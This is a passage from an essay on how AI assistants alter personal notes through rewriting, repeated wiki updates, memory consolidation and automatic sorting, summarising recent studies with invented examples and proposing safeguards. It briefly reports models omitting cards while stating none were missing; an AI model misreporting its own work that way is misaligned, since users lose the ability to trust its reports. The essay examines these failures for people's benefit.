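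The rewrites made the narrators sound as if they had already made sense of what had happened to them. They had fewer words such as "because" and "therefore", and fewer descriptions of events as the narrator lived through them. They had more abstract nouns, such as "realization", and more phrases like "looking back". Someone who wrote a diary entry while confused could later read a version that sounds as if they had worked everything out. Losing "because" could matter even more in notes, where a clause beginning with that word may be the only record of why the person believed something.

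These features only approximate voice, and van Nuenen acknowledges that readers may not notice all of the changes. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that AI-edited text lacked the consistent style of AI-written text, although "notably" appeared 27 times as often as in human writing. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants who edited AI text by hand moved it about half a standard deviation closer to their own style. But people often hand over their notes to avoid that kind of work.

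### A hedged note, rewritten

Take another invented note by the person with the sleep problem:

> Maybe it's the coffee and not the runs? Slept ok Tues bc I skipped the 4pm one, I think. Only one night tho. Ana would say I'm overthinking this.

An assistant might turn it into this:

> Afternoon coffee, rather than evening exercise, appears to be causing my poor sleep. On Tuesday, I skipped my 4 p.m. coffee and slept well. Looking back, I realize that I tend to overthink these things.

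| Original | Rewrite | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Maybe it's the coffee…?" | "Afternoon coffee… appears to be causing my poor sleep" | Confidence: a guess becomes a tentative finding. |
| "the runs" | "evening exercise" | Meaning: the claim now covers exercise the person never mentioned. |
| "Slept ok" | "slept well" | Meaning: an acceptable night becomes a good one. |
| "bc I skipped" | "I skipped… and slept well" | Meaning: a suspected cause becomes a sequence of events. |
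| "I think" | removed | Confidence: a doubt disappears. |
| "Only one night tho" | removed | Confidence: the main reason for caution disappears. |
| "Ana would say I'm overthinking this" | "Looking back, I realize that I tend to overthink these things" | Meaning and voice: a joke about Ana becomes a confession. |
| "Tues", "the 4pm one" | "Tuesday", "my 4 p.m. coffee" | Clarity only: the note is easier to read later. |

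Removing "because" makes the second sentence more cautious, while the new opening makes the whole note more confident. A single certainty score for the note could hide both changes. "I think" is also ambiguous. The person may have been unsure whether skipping coffee helped, or whether they had skipped it at all, so an assistant would have to ask before tidying the sentence.

A lighter edit would keep almost everything:

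> Maybe it's the coffee and not the runs? I slept OK on Tuesday because I skipped the 4 p.m. one, I think. Only one night, though. Ana would say I'm overthinking this.

### Instructions that limit edits

The obvious remedy is to tell the model to leave meaning, confidence and voice alone. This helps, but less than one might hope.

Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their prompts for the scientific sentences: keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the level of certainty. Together these reduced distortion from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrasing and from 64.3% to 41.9% for newspaper rewriting. With the instruction about certainty, models also lowered confidence about as often as they raised it. Across a large collection of notes, the average confidence would then be about right, but many individual notes would still express too much or too little.

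In van Nuenen's study, asking models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average change in style by 32%. The request did more to stop them from adding flourishes than from removing things. First-person pronouns still fell by nearly as much as they did without it. The request seems to have backfired in one case, when Claude rewrote a plain story about messaging a stranger and added "Something inside me shifted", a line with no counterpart in the original.

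Asking a model to check its own work had a similarly limited effect in *Stance Drift*. GPT-5.4 preserved the original position 59.3% of the time by default and 61.3% when told to compare its draft with that position and revise the draft. Having the model check as an impartial reviewer and reason for longer raised this to 77.5%, though it then preserved neutral positions less often.

Smaller edits with a separate check look more promising. In *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026), researchers had a model rewrite 28 whole scientific papers. Every rewrite failed their checks because the model had changed hedges, altered claims of novelty or confused what the authors intended with what they had achieved. The researchers then edited one paragraph at a time and discarded edits that failed automatic checks. One researcher inspected 79 of the surviving rewordings without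 seeing the checkers' verdicts and judged all of them valid. This is only one person's judgment, and the checks had already rejected many edits. Still, an assistant could edit notes in much the same way.

People may still disagree about whether a rewrite has changed the meaning. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), models were told to polish academic claims while preserving their meaning. Human annotators agreed that changes in meaning were uncommon but disagreed about which claims had changed. With a private note, it is at least possible to ask the person who wrote it whether the meaning changed.

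### When the author wants firmer prose

Some changes do no harm. Many people write "maybe" out of habit, and some would be glad to see their point made clearly.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence for this in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political issues. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote another version, which the writers could edit. The writers preferred the AI version 63% of the time, and in just over half of those cases said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

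Other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing how the writers had produced them. On 100-point scales, they rated the AI versions 9.5 points clearer, but they also rated the writers 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme. The effects were about half as large when the model rewrote a full paragraph as when it worked from bullet points. Confidence ratings rose most for writers who had sounded unsure, with a gain of 18.3 points near the bottom of the range and 2.6 near the top.

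The writers said clearer writing would be much more acceptable than more extreme opinions, rating them 80.8 and 35.0 out of 100 on average. But the two changes are hard to separate. Instructing the AI to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the added extremity. Generating several drafts and choosing the one predicted to be closest to the writer's position cut the added extremity by more than half, but the chosen drafts also seemed less clear and less confident, and the share of writers who preferred the AI version fell from 58.9% to 48.8%.

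Sounding confident may help the writer of a political paragraph persuade other people. But a private note is usually read only by its writer, who may later need to know how sure they were when they wrote it. Extra confidence is much less useful there and could easily mislead them.

Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that a model should aim for the text a person would have produced with enough time and effort. This is a sensible standard for an essay, but it works less well for notes. Given more time, the person might have changed their mind, and a note that reflected the new view would no longer record the old one.

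To separate wanted changes from unwanted ones, the person could record how sure they are before the rewrite, for example by giving the coffee theory a 40% chance. Afterward, the assistant could show each important change separately and ask the same two questions used for summaries, "Is this what you meant?" and "Do you prefer it?"

If the answer to both is yes, as it probably would be for "my 4 p.m. coffee", the edit can stay. If the person prefers the new wording but did not mean it when they wrote the note, the new wording expresses a new opinion. Someone who reads that coffee "appears to be causing" their poor sleep and agrees can put that in a new note with today's date and leave "maybe" in the old one.

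## What repeated updating does to a body of notes

A person can check a single rewrite against the note it came from, but this is harder with an LLM wiki. When a new note arrives, the model usually works from that note and from pages it wrote earlier, without rereading the old notes behind those pages. This saves work, which is Karpathy's aim, but a mistake on a page then becomes material for the next version.

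Suppose the model's first page on the three sleep notes reads "Late runs don't affect sleep" and leaves out the coffee. A month later the person writes, "Exhausted all week. Ran Mon and Wed evening." The model reads its page, rules out the runs and adds that stress at work is the likely cause. The person asks whether to move the runs to the morning. The model answers that there is no need and saves the answer as a new page. The wiki now contains three statements that support one another, and all of them depend on the first page's omission of the coffee.

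A page on a recurring subject, such as sleep, could go through many such updates. By Karpathy's figure of 10 to 15 pages edited per source, 100 sources would mean 1,000 to 1,500 page edits. Across 300 pages, that averages three to five edits per page, but the sleep page could easily get 20.

The commenter lidorshimoni asks whether a model's inventions might slowly become the "ground truth" of a wiki this way. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) shows how far a text can drift even when nobody adds anything to it. In the experiment, small models translated short English texts into another language and back 100 times. In one chain through Thai, a story about a lorry driver who paid a fine after his load wrecked a passing car became a story about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation. Translating through French lost far fewer facts, and stricter prompts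 and less random output slowed the loss. Those models are long out of date, but two studies from 2026 found related problems in much stronger ones.

### Twenty edits to the same document

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested what happens to a document when a model edits it repeatedly. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields, including accounting, genealogy and music notation. Each of its 310 test cases has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten editing tasks, and related files that the tasks don't require.

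Scoring such edits is difficult because nobody has a correct version of every edited document to compare with. The researchers therefore paired each task with its reverse. For one charity's accounts, it worked like this:

1. The model splits the ledger into separate files, one for each type of expense.
2. In a new session, the model merges the files back into one ledger in date order.
3. A program compares the result with the original ledger.

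A perfect model would return the original. The program compares content and ignores harmless changes, so changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg in a recipe brings no penalty, while changing it to 800 g brings a large one. Ten of these round trips in a row make 20 interactions.

All 19 models damaged the documents, and on average they lost half of the content by the end. The three best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, finished with scores of 80.9%, 73.1% and 71.5%, an average loss of about 25%. If a model kept the same fraction r of the content at each interaction, then:

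r²⁰ = 0.75, so r = 0.75^(1/20) ≈ 0.986

That is an average loss of about 1.4% per interaction, which someone checking a single update might well miss or accept. The losses came a little faster at first. After two interactions the three models averaged 95.1%, while an even loss would have left them at 97.2%. The losses slowed later but never stopped, and GPT-5.4 fell below 60% after 100 interactions.

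### A few large errors

The 1.4% figure is misleading in a more important way, because the damage was concentrated in some of the edits. Laban and colleagues counted a critical failure whenever one round trip lowered the score by at least 10 points. These failures accounted for more than 80% of the damage done by each of the three best models, which returned the document almost intact in many other rounds. By the twentieth interaction, at least one critical failure had occurred in 38% of Gemini's runs, 50% of Opus's and 55% of GPT-5.4's.

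So one person might use an assistant for months without serious damage, while another loses a large part of a page in one update. Spot checks offer little protection, because if one update in ten causes most of the damage, someone who inspects two of the ten at random has only a one-in-five chance of seeing it.

The errors of better models may also be harder to spot. Weaker models mostly deleted content, which makes a page shorter, while the best ones mostly kept it but introduced errors. Automatic checks using embeddings or GPT-5.4 as a judge also tended to overrate damaged files, which still looked much like the originals. A wiki that relies on a model to check for mistakes could have the same problem.

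Splitting, merging and classifying caused more trouble than small local changes, and a wiki needs a lot of all three. GPT-5.4 also did worse on longer documents. After 20 interactions it scored 91.4% on documents of 1,000 tokens but 59.9% on documents of 10,000. Newton's 12,000-word page on Meta is longer than any of these documents.

Some results are more encouraging. Most of the models could edit Python code without loss. GPT-4o finished with 14.7%, and GPT-5.4, which came only 16 months later, scored much higher. Giving GPT-5.4 tools for reading files and running code lowered its score slightly, to 68.3%, but Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* points out that the tool setup was simple. It describes the benchmark as a stress test and argues that commercial systems can reduce the damage with extra checks.

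Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test with later models, so the 25% is a figure for early 2026. The nearest recent evidence is *WordEval* (2026), which tested eight agent systems on edits in Microsoft Word. Many still struggled with single edits, and even the strongest did worse when a task combined several. But the benchmark measures whether edits are correct, not how damage builds up over many sessions.

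### Agents that rewrite their own notes

An LLM wiki keeps taking in new material, which DELEGATE-52 does not test. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a process closer to this, called consolidation. Many AI agents write down lessons from completed tasks and consult them later. As they complete more tasks, a model merges the new experience into the existing lessons.

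The lessons often helped at first and then got worse. In ScienceWorld, a text game about simple science experiments, they were most useful after about 20 updates and then became less useful through the hundredth, sometimes leaving the agent worse off than with no lessons. In a simulated online shop, an agent scored 0.64 with lessons from eight examples but 0.20 with lessons from 128, the same as with no lessons.

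Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles that it had already solved without memory. It wrote lessons from them one puzzle at a time, with the correct solutions provided. After ten rounds, it could solve only ten of the 19 puzzles (52.6%). (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share it failed, but the body gives 54% as the share it solved, which fits the plotted figure.) When it wrote lessons from all 19 puzzles at once, it still solved all of them, even after 50 rounds of refreshing. The source material was correct both times, so the decline came from updating the lessons piece by piece.

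A larger repeat used 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved at least once in ten attempts without memory. With lessons from ten passes through the material, it solved only 20 of them within ten attempts. Some of this drop could be chance, because the researchers had picked puzzles it had already solved. But that can't easily explain why its average success rate on a single attempt fell from 55.1% after the first pass to 38.5% after the tenth.

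Zhang and colleagues also let four models inspect, revise and delete their lessons however they liked. These are their scores in percent:

| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four models fell from their best score, though some fall is normal because a best score is partly luck. In Zhang and colleagues' results, Claude Sonnet 5 still ended eight points above its score without memory, although they write that every model ended at or below that level. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four, gained almost nothing from its lessons and ended ten points below its score without memory.

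The choice of model for routine upkeep may matter too. When GPT-5.4 wrote a good set of lessons and the much smaller GPT-5-nano took over the updating, the lessons became less useful to all three models that used them. People who pay for their own wiki have a reason to make the same switch, since smaller models are usually cheaper.

### How the lessons went wrong

Zhang and colleagues trace the decline to three causes, each of which has a likely counterpart in private notes.

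When the model had to consolidate after every eight examples, it regularly merged lessons from different types of puzzle. It could tell the types apart when it could keep the raw examples, but it took 568 examples to store all six types. A model updating a sleep page every week might similarly combine bad nights after a run with bad nights after a long flight.

Lessons also lost the conditions under which they applied, details comparable to the coffee remark. In a simulated household, overgeneral lessons mixed up two similar tasks, only one of which required the agent to clean an object before putting it away. On a sequence of 15 science tasks, overgeneral lessons built up in a memory covering every task to date at about five times the rate of a memory made fresh for each task.

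The third cause was overfitting, or learning the details of particular examples instead of what they have in common. After a long series of similar puzzles, the agent could still solve exact repeats but failed on simple variations. Similarly, a page built from one spring's notes might describe how the person slept then as if they always slept that way.

### Rewriting, appending and keeping the records

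To find out which part of updating did the damage, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same examples in the same order but changed what it could see and do. After 400 steps, its accuracy was:

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons in place | 43.2 |
| Only add lessons, while seeing the earlier ones | 50.0 |
| Add and delete lessons, but never edit them | 64.0 |
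| Only add lessons, without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0 |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6 |

Switching to append-only storage recovers 6.8 of the 33.4 points between the top and bottom rows of the table, so the table doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' claims that in-place rewriting is the most damaging single step and that forbidding it recovers most of the gap. Hiding the earlier lessons recovers another 20 points, which suggests that the bigger problem was old lessons influencing new ones. An append-only wiki would still have that problem if the model read its earlier pages before adding to them.

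Allowing deletion also helped, probably because one bad lesson can do a lot of harm. In the online shop, removing a single lesson that kept the agent clicking to the next page instead of buying something raised its success rate.

Raw records were not always best. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone apps, lessons beat every version of the records for two of the four models. Records also pile up until a model can no longer read them all at once. Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually have to compress them, but object to forcing a rewrite after every new experience.

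### Files, puzzles and a person's ideas

Neither study measures what happens to someone's ideas. DELEGATE-52 measures whether a file's contents stay intact, and it includes only edits that a second instruction can reverse. That rules out summarizing and most changes of style, which make up much of what an assistant does to notes. A wiki page should also change when its owner learns something, so a difference from an earlier version isn't necessarily damage.

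Zhang and colleagues measure how many tasks an agent completes, but that measure doesn't suit a page about someone's late father. The page's owner might care only that it is true to what they remember. A page could help an agent give good advice and still contain an opinion wrongly attributed to its owner.

The percentages could be too high or too low for private notes. Karpathy reads the updates and corrects the model as he goes, while no person stepped in during these experiments. But GPT-5.4's lessons got worse even though it could see the right answers to the puzzles, and a diary has no right answers to check against. The way the errors arose seems more likely to carry over than their size, because a model that builds on its own pages will inherit their mistakes whatever the subject.

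### Keeping a way back

Storing the original notes where the model can't change them makes it possible to rebuild the wiki pages from scratch, though it doesn't prevent errors on them. The puzzle results are a good argument for rebuilding, as is a test on household tasks, where lessons from piecemeal updates scored 17 to 38 points lower than lessons from a single pass. A person could occasionally throw away the page on sleep and have the model write a new one from all the dated notes. In a comment on Karpathy's plan, distorx describes treating a search index this way, as a "throwaway" that software can rebuild from the notes at any time. A rebuilt page can have the ordinary faults of a summary, but it won't inherit the old page's faults. It will also lose any corrections the person made on the old page, unless they saved them as separate notes.

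Append-only notes preserve the order in which someone changed their mind. The 20-point difference above is a reason to have the model write each new entry from the new note alone and only then compare it with the older ones. The drawback of append-only notes is a longer page full of outdated claims that the person or the model has to read through.

Provenance matters most for answers the model has saved. If each statement has a link to its source and a label showing whether the person or the model wrote it, the person can discover that no note mentioned stress at work. The model can also leave out its own conclusions when it rebuilds the page. lidorshimoni raises the idea of tying claims to exact quotations from the originals. Ordinary software can check that a quotation is accurate without using a model, but an accurate quotation can still omit relevant details, such as the coffee.

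Karpathy's wiki also has a version history because it is stored in git, which records successive versions of files. A person who suspects an error can see what changed and restore an old page. Smaller edits would make the history easier to read. *PatchWrite* (2026) describes a tool that changes a few lines of an AI-drafted scientific manuscript at a time and keeps a change only if the document still compiles and its numbers match the evidence. After an improvement to the prompt, every proposed edit in a test of 192 jobs passed these checks, but only 84.9% properly fixed the fault. Private notes have no equivalent test of whether an edit is right, though software could at least confirm that the other lines stayed the same.

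Most of these safeguards depend on people checking their original notes, and there seems to be no research on how often people with such wikis do so. Newton did so before discussing a story in public, when a mistake would have been embarrassing. Few people have a reason like that to check a page about their own sleep. An app could make checking quicker by showing the original sentence beside each claim. Keeping the originals still helps someone who never looks at them, because a model can rebuild the pages from them, but nobody who knows what the notes meant will have checked the new pages.

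## Whose categories are used when notes are sorted and linked

People record what they think in their folders, tags and links as well as in the text of their notes. An assistant that reorganizes the notes can erase the thinking recorded in their arrangement, even if it keeps the original text.

### How software sorts and links notes

A typical program works like this:

1. It converts each note into an embedding.
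2. It compares the embeddings, usually by cosine similarity.
3. It links every pair of notes that scores above a threshold, or divides the notes into clusters, or does both.
4. A language model reads the notes in each cluster and names it.
5. The program inserts the links and files each note under its cluster's name.

Small changes to the threshold can greatly change how many links the program adds. The 7,500 notes that distorx keeps form about 28 million pairs. If one pair in 10,000 meets the threshold, the program adds about 2,800 links, or fewer than one for the average note. If one pair in 100 meets it, the program adds about 281,000 links, or 75 for the average note, and hardly anyone would read them all.

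Clustering also depends on a choice, because k-means, a common method, requires someone to set the number of clusters in advance. The program places that many center points among the embeddings, assigns each note to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its notes, and repeats the last two steps until the notes stop changing clusters. If the programmer chooses five, the notes end up in five clusters, even if their owner thinks of them as twelve projects. Other tools skip clustering and use a fixed list. NoteBar's developers chose its 20 categories, which include task, insight and idea.

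### Connections that similarity can miss

Imagine that the person with the sleep problem also bakes bread and is thinking about taking a job that starts at 6:30 in the morning. Their notes include these five:

- Sleep: "Late run, slept fine. So not the runs?? Though I skipped coffee."
- Article: "Evening exercise keeps some people awake (article Ana sent)."
- Bread: "Finally rose! New flour, hotter oven. Which one did it?"
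- Recipe: "Rye loaf: 500 g flour, 380 g water, 230 °C."
- Bus: "5:40 bus only runs on weekdays."

The similarity scores below are invented too, but they follow the usual pattern, in which notes on the same subject score high.

| Pair | Similarity | What connects the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep and article | 0.86 | Both concern exercise and sleep. |
| Bread and recipe | 0.83 | Both concern baking. |
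| Sleep and bread | 0.27 | The person changed two things at once and can't tell which one worked. |
| Sleep and bus | 0.18 | Both affect whether the person should take the job. |

With a threshold of 0.8, the program adds the first two links. The first is useful because the two notes have no words in common, and a search for "run" would have missed the article. But the link between sleep and bread might help more. Someone who saw those notes side by side could realize they should test the coffee and the runs on separate nights. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would add that link, along with a huge number of useless ones.

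A language model that read both notes would probably identify the parallel, but in many systems the model reads only the pairs that a similarity search has selected. Some tools also use embeddings to group what people see. *Scanvas* (2026) describes a design tool with a button that places similar idea cards close together on a canvas. The sleep and bread notes would probably end up far apart.

The job is a harder case because none of the five notes mentions it. The person may think about it every day and see no need to write it down. A better model might guess the connection, but not reliably, because it exists only in the person's head.

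### What folders do for the people who make them

The person could make that connection visible by putting the sleep and bus notes in a folder called "Job?". Jones, Phuwanartnurak and colleagues (2005), in *Don't Take My Folders Away!*, found that people often organize files around a project in this way. They asked 14 people to show how they kept the information for one project, such as teaching a course. All 14 said at first that they made folders to get back to their files, but 13 refused when the interviewer asked whether they would give up the folders for an ideal search tool that was fast, private and effortless.

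Some people interviewed wanted to keep their folders because they didn't trust search, and some because they wanted to be sure everything they needed was in one place. Jones and colleagues give these reasons less weight because, outside the interview, nobody has to choose between folders and search. Other people said folders helped them see how things were related or reminded them what to do. One said making the folders helped her understand her information.

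Early in planning her wedding, one participant had a wedding folder with six subfolders and more than 30 loose files. Three months later, she had moved most of those files into subfolders, many of which were for decisions such as the dress, the invitations and the cake. She looked at the folders to "see what needed to be done". For 11 of the 14 participants, at least three quarters of the project's subfolders stood for parts of the project.

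Clustering could reproduce some of this plan, since files about dresses resemble one another. But it can't produce an empty folder, which in a plan may stand for a decision the person hasn't made yet. One participant kept a set of empty folders to copy for each new course he took. People also put "aa" at the start of a folder's name to move it to the top of the list, and an assistant might easily take those letters for a typo and remove them.

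One person whom Ferreira and colleagues interviewed said that moving something to another folder was the closest thing to checking off an item on a paper list. If an assistant moved the files, their location would no longer show what that person had finished.

People may also have good reasons to leave notes unsorted. For *The Marks are on the Knowledge Worker*, Kidd (1994) interviewed 12 people in fields such as design, law and advertising. Many had papers all over their desks and floors, but changes to this apparent mess seriously disrupted their work. The layout helped them remember what they had been thinking about, for example after a phone call. Kidd argues that they could not sensibly file a note until it had changed how they thought, because until then they didn't know what they would use it for. Jones and colleagues credit Thomas Malone's 1983 study of office desks with the related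 point that people easily forget paper once they have filed it out of sight.

An assistant that cleared a person's inbox every night could therefore do harm by choosing a category too early and by hiding the reminder. Kidd's interviewees, however, rarely consulted what they had already filed, and one took "a great many notes" but seldom used them. For people like that, automatically filing old notes would do little harm and probably little good.

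Kidd goes further and advises designers to avoid tools that try to "understand" a person's information, because only that person can give it meaning. Twelve interviews are too few to support such a broad rule, and models now interpret ordinary sentences far better than any software could in 1994. But even a perfect interpretation of a note may not show what its owner will do with it, which is the difficulty Shipper describes.

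### Do folders help people find things?

If people only want to find things again, their own folders may not be worth protecting. Whittaker, Matthews and colleagues (2011), in *Am I wasting my time organizing email?*, recorded more than 85,000 actions as 345 long-term users of an email program looked for old messages. People who had built complex folders relied on them, but the folders were inefficient and did not help them find messages more successfully. Search and threading, which groups the messages in a conversation, worked better.

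This is much better evidence about finding files than the interviews are, because it records what many people did. All 14 people in the folder study gave finding files as their first reason for having folders, so some of them may have worked hard on folders that didn't help them much with finding files.

The email study, however, can't show whether a folder works as a plan. Email is also easier to search than private notes, because each message has a sender, a date and usually a subject line. Someone looking for "Late run?" six years later may not remember which words they used. Similarity search could help, since it doesn't need the exact words.

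The result also weakens the case for assistants that build folders. If search already works better than folders, someone who only wants to find things may need better search more than new folders.

### Borrowing other people's categories

An assistant's categories are a little like a stranger's, and people sometimes work well with a stranger's categories. Fisher, Counts and Kittur (2012), in *Distributed Sensemaking*, had people organize and annotate web search results in "knowledge maps". According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Picking the Brains of Strangers Improves Efforts To Make Sense of Online Information* (2012), each of 21 Microsoft employees made three maps on different subjects, one from scratch, one based on a single stranger's map, and one based on a map that four other people had revised. They worked fastest with the revised map and rated the results best, but they preferred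 starting from scratch to using a single stranger's map.

The way others had organized the material helped more than the material itself, especially when people had different goals. The university gives the example of two gardeners in different climates, who need different seeds but can both use headings such as "design ideas" and "how to".

A model learns from text by many people, so its categories may be more like the revised map than like one stranger's. If so, they should be most useful when a subject is new to the person but familiar to many others. Someone who has just started reading about sleep could reasonably borrow headings such as "light", "caffeine" and "exercise". The categories should help less with that person's notes on a decision about a job, because no earlier users have worked out how to organize that decision.

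### How AI categories compare with people's

*Card Sorting Simulator* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2025) compared how people and language models group the same cards. The researchers used 28 earlier studies in which a total of 1,399 people had sorted labeled cards into groups, a method designers use to plan menus and websites. One deck had 10 cards and another had 55. The researchers combined each study's results into one set of groups and had models sort the same cards. On average, 11 or 12 cards would have had to move for GPT-4o's groups to match the people's, and between 10 and 11 for Claude's and Gemini's.

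Some of the models' categories were too general. In a study about finance, a large share of the cards went under "Financial operations", while people made several smaller groups based on how they understood the operations and expected to use them. Other categories were too narrow, containing only a few cards that people had grouped with other cards for more practical reasons. Giving the models more context, such as the instructions and who the participants were, made no significant difference.

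Agreement fell as the decks grew. On a scale where 1 means identical groups, GPT-4o and the other models averaged 0.77 for small decks and 0.65 for large ones. The most common error was leaving cards out, sometimes with a statement at the end that none were missing. Ordinary software can catch this by counting the notes before and after an assistant sorts them.

The models date from early 2025 or before, and two of the three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, which sells card-sorting software. A single participant would also have disagreed somewhat with the combined groups, so the study doesn't show that models sort worse than a typical person. The comparison with a group matters more for private notes, because even a model that matched the group exactly could sort one person's notes in a way that made no sense to them.

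NoteBar's test notes are even less like a real person's notes. GPT-4o wrote all of them while playing characters based on the Myers-Briggs personality types, each with an eight-week plan of daily life. An automated process then labeled the notes and used GPT-4o to check the labels. More than 60% of the labels were "task", and "solution" appeared only once.

Wisoff and colleagues trained three classifiers on this material. The best had an accuracy of 0.78 and an F1 score of 0.76. F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the program assigns:

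F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the classifier's labels that were correct, and recall is the share of the correct labels that it found. Here, "correct" means that the classifier agreed with the automated labels. The scores don't measure whether those categories would suit someone who had written the notes for their own use. Wisoff and colleagues had a good reason to use artificial notes, since real ones are private. They planned to let people accept, reject or edit NoteBar's suggestions, but had not built that feature. They report that a preliminary user study showed gains in efficiency and engagement, but give no data from it.

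### When people can rearrange what AI makes

*MeetMap* (2025), a small study of ten pairs of people, tested ways to map a discussion with AI during an online meeting. In one version, a model wrote short notes and the people arranged them into a map. In another, the model also built the map. People felt more in control when they built the map themselves and said that doing so gave them more chances to make sense of the discussion. They also found it easier to edit AI-written notes than a partner's because it felt less intrusive. If that carries over to private notes, people may be quite willing to overrule an assistant's categories.

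The second study, *MindTrellis* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), had 12 people make slide decks with the help of a graph of concepts. One tool let them rearrange the graph and add their own ideas, while the other did not. They rated the editable tool significantly higher for organizing knowledge and found it less frustrating. But they also liked that its graph grew gradually instead of appearing all at once, so the ratings can't show how much of the benefit came from editing.

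Both studies measured people's opinions about documents or meetings. Such material is easier to give to 12 or 20 strangers than ten years of someone's diary. Whether people learn more by building a map themselves is a separate question.

Timing may matter as well. *Beyond One User and One Model* (2026) cites earlier research in which analysts resisted AI structure early in their work but welcomed AI later as a check. This fits Kidd's account of notes that people aren't ready to file. The paper also recommends linking every AI-made theme to the quotations behind it. For example, if a model groups different experiences of disability under one label, the researchers should be able to read the quotations it used and decide whether they belong together.

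### Adding links and replacing categories

Adding a link leaves the notes and the person's folders intact. The person can ignore or delete a wrong link, and an assistant that marks the links it adds can also remove them all at once. But 75 automatic links on a note would bury the two that the person made. An assistant could avoid this by showing a few suggestions in a separate list.

Replacing someone's folders can do more damage than replacing a summary. A model can rebuild a summary from the original notes, but not the folders, because the notes don't record why the person put a bus timetable next to a sleep diary. Anyone who lets an assistant replace their categories should first save a copy of the old arrangement, including the empty folders.

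An AI can also suggest categories and leave the final choice to the user. *Irec* (2025) describes a prototype in which a model suggests tags for study notes and the user can confirm, change or reject them. Ferreira and colleagues found that people wanted to create their own structure and kept changing it, but they suggest that starting with no structure might overwhelm some users. Those users could start with a few suggested folders and change them later.

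An assistant can also add its own categories while keeping the person's. The sleep note could stay in "Job?" and also appear in an automatic list called "Sleep and exercise". Deleting the list would not change the folder. Unsorted notes could also appear in such lists while staying in the inbox, where the person will see them.

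## Whether different people's ideas become more alike

Many people use the same few assistants, so similar changes to everyone's notes could make different people's notes more alike. Researchers call this homogenization, and the word can mean three things:

- People express their ideas in more similar words.
- People have more similar ideas.
- One person's own notes become less varied.

Any of these can happen without the others. An assistant that gave everyone's notes the same style could leave their ideas as different as before. If it merged all of someone's notes into two long pages on sleep and work, the notes might become less varied but still differ from other people's.

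### How researchers measure similarity

Researchers usually measure how alike people's ideas are by the average pairwise distance between their texts. The distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and researchers average it over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of n people.

Say three people each write a note about a bad night, and an assistant tidies the notes without changing any claims:

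| Original | Tidied version |
|---|---|
| "4pm coffee again. Awake till 2!!" | "I had coffee at 4 p.m. again and was awake until 2 a.m." |
| "Blind still broken so streetlight on me all night" | "My blind is still broken, so the streetlight was on me all night." |
| "Phone in bed till midnight, then hours of lying there, ugh" | "I was on my phone in bed until midnight, and then I lay there for hours." |

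To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose an embedding has only four numbers, which stand for coffee, light, phones and a polished style.

- Before: (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). Each pair has a cosine of 0, so the average distance is 1.
- After: (1, 0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Each pair has a cosine of 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5, so the average distance is 0.5.

The average distance has halved, although each person still makes the same claims. Real embeddings don't keep style in a separate number, so nobody can simply delete it.

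One way to avoid this problem is to rewrite all the texts in the same style before comparing them. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, did this with 200 product ideas from students and 200 from GPT-4. GPT-4's ideas were much more alike than the students' ideas. After another model rewrote all 400 in one style, 80% to 90% of the difference remained, so most of it came from the ideas themselves.

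Researchers can also label the main idea in each text and count the distinct ideas. A plain count gives a rare idea as much weight as a common one, so some researchers use the effective number of ideas, e^H, where H = −Σ p ln p and p is each idea's share of the total. With two ideas, the effective number is 2 if they are equally common and about 1.4 if one has a 90% share.

### Why ideas might converge

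*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews the likely causes. Models learn to predict the next piece of text by training on huge collections that overrepresent some languages and cultures. Likely continuations tend to be common ones, so unusual expressions and views appear less often in their output.

Labs then train models to give answers that people prefer, which can narrow the range of answers further. Suppose 60% of raters prefer "time is a river" to "time is a thief". A model that always answers "river" will please the raters most often, so training can lead it to give that answer almost every time, even though only a modest majority prefer it.

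The third cause is that many people use the same models. Even a model that can produce many ideas may give everyone the same one, because each conversation starts with no record of the ideas it gave other people. When Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4o write product ideas in long lists, the average distance between ideas was 0.679. When they asked for a single idea per session, which is closer to what happens when a hundred people each ask once, the distance fell to 0.452.

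### When a model supplies the ideas

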